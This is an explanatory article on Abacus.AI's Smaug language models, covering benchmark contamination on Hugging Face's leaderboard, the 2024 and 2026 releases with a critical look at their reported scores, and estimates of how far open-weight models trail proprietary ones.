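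distantquant first reported an EQ-Bench score of 70.96 for Smaug-72B against Miqu's 82.91, and claimed that a model with 7 billion parameters had beaten Smaug with 78.7. The 70.96 came from a faulty compressed copy of Smaug. The corrected score was 79.75, which put Smaug ahead of the smaller model and cut Miqu's lead from 12 points to about 3. Abacus.AI staff replied that this undermined the original complaint. distantquant stood by the MT-Bench result and said that Smaug had been through too much DPO.

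These scores show that Smaug-72B was not the best open-weight model at everything, despite its first place on the leaderboard. They are weaker evidence of gaming, because Miqu's developers may have trained it more for chat, and the two MT-Bench scores came from different people, possibly with different settings. Abacus.AI staff also could not find ARC or MMLU scores for Miqu, so nobody in the thread could tell whether Smaug did better than Miqu on leaderboard tests and worse elsewhere. A rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, would have tested the complaint about usability more directly, but neither side cited one.

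One user who ran the full, uncompressed model found that its answers included paragraphs unrelated to the prompt and stray words such as "CONTEXT INFORMATION". Abacus.AI had not seen the problem. The tester in *Add Smaug 72B* made a fresh compressed copy and still got poor answers. The tester also found similar complaints about an earlier version of MoMo, so at least some of the problems may predate Abacus.AI's work on the model.

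### What became of the leaderboard

Hugging Face was already dealing with contaminated models before Smaug-72B arrived. In the winter of 2023–24, a user reported in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* that two popular fine-tuning datasets, used by many of the leading 7-billion-parameter models, contained TruthfulQA questions. Hugging Face staff tested the suspected models, confirmed contamination on at least TruthfulQA, and began to flag such models and hide them from the default view. A list of suspected models in one reply contained some mistakes, since one company on it had used a cleaned version of the data.

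Merging made the problem much harder to contain. Developers can combine the parameters of two models into a third without any training, and the highest-scoring models were the obvious choices. Contaminated models ended up in merges, which were then merged again. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* traces one model suspected of contamination, Marcoroni-7B-v3, whose descendants stayed on the leaderboard after its owners had deleted it. The developer mlabonne, who had unknowingly built on such models, was embarrassed and wanted all of them flagged, "including mine of course".

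Hugging Face staff said that they had to check each reported model individually and had no good way to make developers declare their parent models or training data. A high leaderboard score in February 2024 therefore came with no guarantee about how the developer had achieved it.

Other models overtook Smaug-72B before the ranking closed, though by less than a point. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests, explaining that GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions had got into fine-tuning datasets and that some of the tests were flawed. MMLU contained wrong answers, and the GSM8K test treated a colon as the end of a model's answer, which cut off models that wrote at length.

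leaderboard-pr-bot posted Smaug-72B's results on the new tests:

| Test | What it contains | Smaug-72B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Explicit instructions, such as using no capital letters | 51.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks, including detecting sarcasm | 42.42 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder MMLU questions with ten choices | 40.46 |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems of a math benchmark | 17.75 |
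| MuSR | Long reasoning problems, such as murder mysteries | 15.39 |
| GPQA | PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry | 9.62 |
| **Average** | | **29.56** |

Most of the fall from 80 to 30 would have happened to any model of the time, because the questions were much harder and Hugging Face now subtracted the points a model could get by guessing. For example, the 9.62 on GPQA corresponds to answering about 32% of its four-choice questions correctly.

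*Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the first new ranking with 43.02, followed by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. Both are about the same size as Smaug-72B but came out after it, so they may simply have been better. Some models moved by as many as 59 places between the old and new rankings. Measuring how much of Smaug's lead came from training on ARC and HellaSwag would require comparing it with MoMo and Qwen-72B on the new tests.

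The second version lasted less than a year. On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead", and recommended Chatbot Arena as the first place to look for the best model. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it among the team's archived projects, with over 11,000 models tested since 2023. One commenter was furious and thought Hugging Face only needed to change the test questions every few months.

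## Later Smaug models and the gap to proprietary models, 2024 to 2026

Abacus.AI later used the Smaug name for fine-tunes of open-weight models that were strong at the time, first in 2024 and again from September 2026.

### The 2024 models

Smaug-34B was trained with the same method and data as Smaug-72B. It started from bagel-34b-v0.2, a fine-tune of the Chinese company 01.AI's Yi-34B-200k. It scored 76.66 on MMLU, half a point below Smaug-72B, with less than half the parameters. Abacus AI called it the best model of its size at release but gave no scores for bagel, so it is unclear how much the DPOP training improved the model.

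By the end of March 2024, Abacus.AI had fine-tuned Alibaba's next model, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, to make Smaug-2-72B. According to Featherless' *Smaug-2-72B* (2024), the fine-tune scored 8.53 on MT-Bench, against 8.34 for its base. It solved 66.5% of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, while the base solved 56.7%, a difference of about 16 problems. The first Smaug-72B had scored 7.76 on MT-Bench, but most of the improvement came with Alibaba's new base model.

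Abacus.AI compared *Smaug-Llama-3-70B-Instruct*, its fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3, directly with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a top proprietary model. On the model's page, it reported MT-Bench averages of 9.21 for Smaug, 9.19 for GPT-4 Turbo and 9.01 for the base model, and called Smaug "on par with GPT-4-Turbo" on that test. Over the test's 160 answers, the grades total 1,473, 1,470 and 1,441 points respectively, out of a possible 1,600. Smaug's three-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo is negligible, and with all three models averaging above 9 out of 10, the test had little room left to distinguish them.

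The results were very different on Arena-Hard, a harder test on the same page. A judge model compares each answer with one from the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 50 by definition. Smaug scored 56.7, up from the base model's 41.1, but the then-current GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.6. Some of Smaug's gain over the base model may also reflect length, since its answers were 13% longer and judge models tend to favor longer answers. Abacus.AI's own overview, *Open-Source Generative AI*, puts the error rate of judge models at up to 40% on hard math and reasoning questions.

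The smaller *Llama-3-Smaug-8B* scored 8.33 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.10 for its base model. It scored higher on first answers and tied on follow-ups. Abacus.AI also released *Smaug-Qwen2-72B-Instruct*, named after the Alibaba model that led Hugging Face's redesigned leaderboard. In August 2024 it renamed the series with the release of *Dracarys-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct*, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 for writing code.

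### The three models of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Abacus.AI announced three models in a press release, *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026). It had trained them to work as agents, which carry out a task by repeatedly running a command or calling another tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The company's post *Introducing the Smaug Line* describes the training data as human-selected records of real agent work, plus synthetic examples based on hard problems.

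The main benchmark for all three was LiveBench, whose developers regularly replace its questions so that models cannot have trained on them. The overall score is the average of seven categories, including agentic coding.

| Model | Base model | Overall: base | Overall: Smaug | Agentic coding: base | Agentic coding: Smaug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaug Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.2 | 77.4 | 46.8 | 61.1 |
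| Smaug Mini | Qwen3.8 27B | 75.3 | 76.9 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| Smaug Agentic | Kimi K3 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 62.2 | 64.6 |

Smaug Flash improved the most, by 3.2 points overall and 14.3 on agentic coding, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the overall gain. Abacus.AI says that DeepSeek V4 Flash is cheap and fast but gets confused or repeats itself on long tasks with many tool calls. To fix this, the company trained three LoRA adapters, two on worked examples and one on preference pairs, and merged them into the model's attention layers, leaving the rest unchanged. The other two base models already scored above 61 on agentic coding, so they had less to fix there.

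Smaug Mini gained 1.6 points overall on LiveBench, mainly in mathematics, reasoning and language, but scored slightly lower on agentic coding, the line's intended focus. Smaug Agentic gained 0.3 points overall but got worse in four of the seven categories.

Abacus.AI compared Flash and Mini with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which scored lower than both overall, at 76.0. It also compared Mini with Claude Opus 4.6 (74.5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (73.6). These were fairly easy comparisons, since Opus 4.6 was seven months old by then and Anthropic already had the stronger Claude Fable 5. Abacus.AI compared only Smaug Agentic with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaug Agentic beat both on LiveBench's agentic coding, where Fable 5 scored 62.2 and Sol scored 56.2. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 69.9, behind Fable 5 at 70.0 and Sol at 73.0.

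### Shorter reasoning in Smaug Agentic

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 39 times as many as Smaug-72B, but uses only 104 billion of them at each step. According to *Smaug-Agentic* (2026), Abacus.AI trained Kimi K3 on filtered records of coding tasks in which a model used tools over many turns. This supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the next piece of text in each example.

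The records also contained the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Abacus.AI left this text in the examples but excluded it from the loss, so training pushed the model toward the recorded commands and answers without teaching it to copy the reasoning. On its *Research* page, the company argues that ordinary fine-tuning often damages a model's reasoning by overwriting it.

The clearest effect was on the longest stretches of reasoning. Abacus.AI ran Kimi K3 and Smaug Agentic with the same settings on the 288 subproblems of SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The median length barely changed, from 2,138 characters with Kimi K3 to 2,062 with Smaug Agentic. But the 99th percentile, the length that only 1% of cases exceed, fell 38%, from 96,112 characters to 59,902. Only Kimi K3 hit the output limit before finishing, which happened twice.

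Only about three of the 288 subproblems lie beyond the 99th percentile, so the exact ratio could easily change in another run. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the reduction grows steadily from the middle of the range to the top. On a test with long documents, the 99th percentile fell to 0.55 of the original while the median rose a little. The model's visible answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, were about as long as before, so it did not simply become brief. A company that pays for every word its agents generate could benefit more from shortening the longest runs than from gaining a point on a benchmark.

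The test scores are less flattering. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model carries out tasks on a command line, Smaug Agentic scored 86.5 and Kimi K3, its base model, scored 88.3. Even this comparison favors Smaug. Abacus.AI used a program called Terminus 2 to pass the model's commands to the computer, while the published K3 score came from Moonshot's Kimi Code. With Kimi Code, Smaug Agentic scored only 76.4, almost 12 points below K3. Perhaps the training suited one way of issuing commands at the expense of another. The table shows the 86.5, and a note underneath gives the 76.4.

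### How far the tables can be trusted

Abacus.AI tested Smaug Agentic itself but copied nearly all of the Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 scores from Moonshot's model card. This matters because the differences in score are small. Smaug Agentic leads K3 by about one question on GPQA Diamond, by one question in 100 on the long-document test, and by about three tasks in 113 on DeepSWE, where Abacus.AI reported its best run instead of an average.

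Abacus.AI repaired a fault in SciCode that had made 12 of the subproblems impossible to solve, then compared Smaug's score with K3's published one, which presumably came from the unrepaired test. Smaug's lead of 2.1 points is about six subproblems, so solving half of the 12 repaired ones would be enough to explain it. Abacus.AI had also run K3 on SciCode to measure how long its reasoning was, but the model card doesn't give K3's score from that run.

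The Flash table's comparison is more reliable on LiveBench, where Abacus.AI tested both models in the same way, than on the other three tests, where it used base-model scores reported by others. Those three include AutomationBench (office-style tasks with software tools), which shows a gain of 13.7 points, and NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole code repository from a description), which shows a gain of 19. Such scores can vary with who runs the test. Claude Sonnet 5's AutomationBench score is 34.67 in the Flash table, where Abacus.AI copied it, and 36.2 in the Mini table, where Abacus.AI ran the test.

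Smaug Mini's largest gain is probably not real. On JobBench, a test of professional tasks, the table lists it at 50.5 and its base model, Qwen3.8 27B, at 33.4, and a note implies that Abacus.AI ran both. But elsewhere on its *Research* page, the company attributes the same 33.4 to Alibaba's model card. The base model's scores on NL2Repo-Bench and IFBench, a test of following instructions, also match the card exactly. Abacus.AI probably copied all three scores from the card, though it could have reproduced them.

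The second listing is for Smaug-Uncensored, another fine-tune of Qwen3.8 27B, which Abacus.AI trained to stop refusing requests. It is useful here as a rough control, because the company tested it on the same benchmarks without having trained it specifically for agent work:

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Smaug-Uncensored | Smaug Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | 33.4 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 42.3 | 46.3 | 55.8 |
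| IFBench | 79.5 | 79.0 | 82.0 |

Smaug-Uncensored gained about 17 points on JobBench, almost exactly as much as Smaug Mini. It may have picked up some skill from the stronger answers in its training data, but a difference between Alibaba's and Abacus.AI's test setups seems a simpler explanation for both gains. Mini's gain on NL2Repo-Bench is more credible because Mini scored 9.5 points higher than Smaug-Uncensored there.

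LiveBench has a different weakness because Abacus.AI helped to make it. *Open-Source Generative AI* states that "we developed LiveBench" and refers to "our leaderboard". The questions have fixed answers, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model's preferences. But the company knows the benchmark's format unusually well, which can help even with new questions. These questions were not entirely new, since Abacus.AI used the set of 25 June 2026, which already existed when it further trained Kimi K3, released in July, and Qwen3.8 27B, released in August.

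There is no sign that Abacus.AI trained on LiveBench questions. Smaug Mini got worse at agentic coding and Smaug Agentic got worse in four of seven categories, which would be unlikely if it had. LiveBench's public leaderboard lists both models, but this is not an independent check because Abacus.AI also helped develop LiveBench. None of the results on Abacus.AI's pages came from an unconnected tester. Few people may have tried the largest model, since its Hugging Face page showed 117 downloads in a month.

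### Smaug-Uncensored and the smaller releases

For Smaug-Uncensored, Abacus.AI went back to preference pairs. It used DPO with a supervised term, which addresses the same problem as DPOP. On prompts that the base model refused, the preferred answer was a full reply from a stronger teacher model. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that look risky fell from 45.2% to 2.3%. The share of questions censored in China that the model answered factually rose from 44.9% to 90.3%, as graded by another language model. The model also no longer firmly refuses dangerous requests, and Abacus.AI warns that any public service using it would need its own safety filter.

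Abacus.AI has also given the Smaug name to an image detector that tries to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. In the company's test, it caught 86.7% of generated images at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of real ones, compared with 77.4% for the next-best open detector.

Smaug-Decisions, a reported model of November 2026, is harder to confirm. The *Abacus.AI* page of the directory LLM Reference dates it to 2 November and lists it under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Another page, *Smaug Models by Abacus.AI*, adds that it has 8.6 billion parameters and accepts several kinds of input, including audio. That page also lists a smaller Smaug-Audio-Decisions-0.7B and an October model called Smaug-Humanizer. Abacus.AI's own overview mentions none of these models. The directory is not very reliable, since it dates Smaug-72B to December 2023 and leaves out the three September models, but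 it would be odd for a directory to list a nonexistent model with a license and an exact release date. Smaug-Decisions probably exists, but nothing is known about how well it works.

### The measured gap since early 2024

In February 2024, VentureBeat wrote that open-weight models might soon rival proprietary ones. By some measures, open-weight models were still more than a year behind. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.0. Yi-34B, the November 2023 model from which Smaug-34B descends, scores 117.4. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scores 121.2, though its range of uncertainty overlaps with GPT-4's. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 had clearly passed the first GPT-4, with a score of 133.1, but OpenAI had newer models by then.

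Since proprietary models keep improving, researchers usually express the gap as a delay, the time since a proprietary model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, averaged this delay over 18 benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the same firm's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete. Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used a composite ranking called AI World, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技.

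| Period | Open-weight models behind by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Up to June 2026 | just under 5 months | Dborin |
| September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| November 2026 | 2 to 5 months | Reynolds and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

Epoch AI's figures are somewhat generous to open-weight models. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up once the proprietary model is no longer significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the gap would be six months instead of four. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low because open-weight models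 tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because proprietary labs do not release all of their best models.

Mozilla calculated its estimate from two figures. Proprietary models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and the length they could handle had been doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes 4.4 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, wrote in the heading above these numbers that open models "caught up on capability and price". In its own ranking for 1 September, proprietary models held the top four places and open-weight models the next four.

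It is not clear that the gap is closing. Dborin extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the delay would reach zero around 3 December 2026, but didn't believe it because the average over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat. On that day, Raschka measured a delay of 93 days on a related index. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The delay grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate depends a lot on its date. The delay at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026, which is not a steady decline.

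Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are more optimistic in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open-weight models took half as long in each new era as in the one before to match the era's first proprietary model. Even so, the gap may not be shrinking, because proprietary labs may have released several better models by the time an open-weight model matches the first one.

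The average also hides large differences between tasks. Open-weight models were close to proprietary ones in coding, where Abacus.AI had concentrated its training, but far behind in some other areas. 凤凰网科技 reported from the Hugging Face study that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, each solved 69% of the tasks on DeepSWE, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, while most of the open-weight models got less than 10%. Mozilla found a similar weakness with very long texts. When models had to find several facts in a text of about a million tokens (word fragments), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

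Most of the progress that kept the gap this small came from China. Abacus.AI is based in San Francisco and used Meta's Llama for several models in 2024, but all three of its September 2026 Smaug models have Chinese base models, as Smaug-72B did. Building on Chinese models is common among American developers. Most open-weight models above 100 billion parameters released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a news report on a Hugging Face study. In Raschka's December comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.
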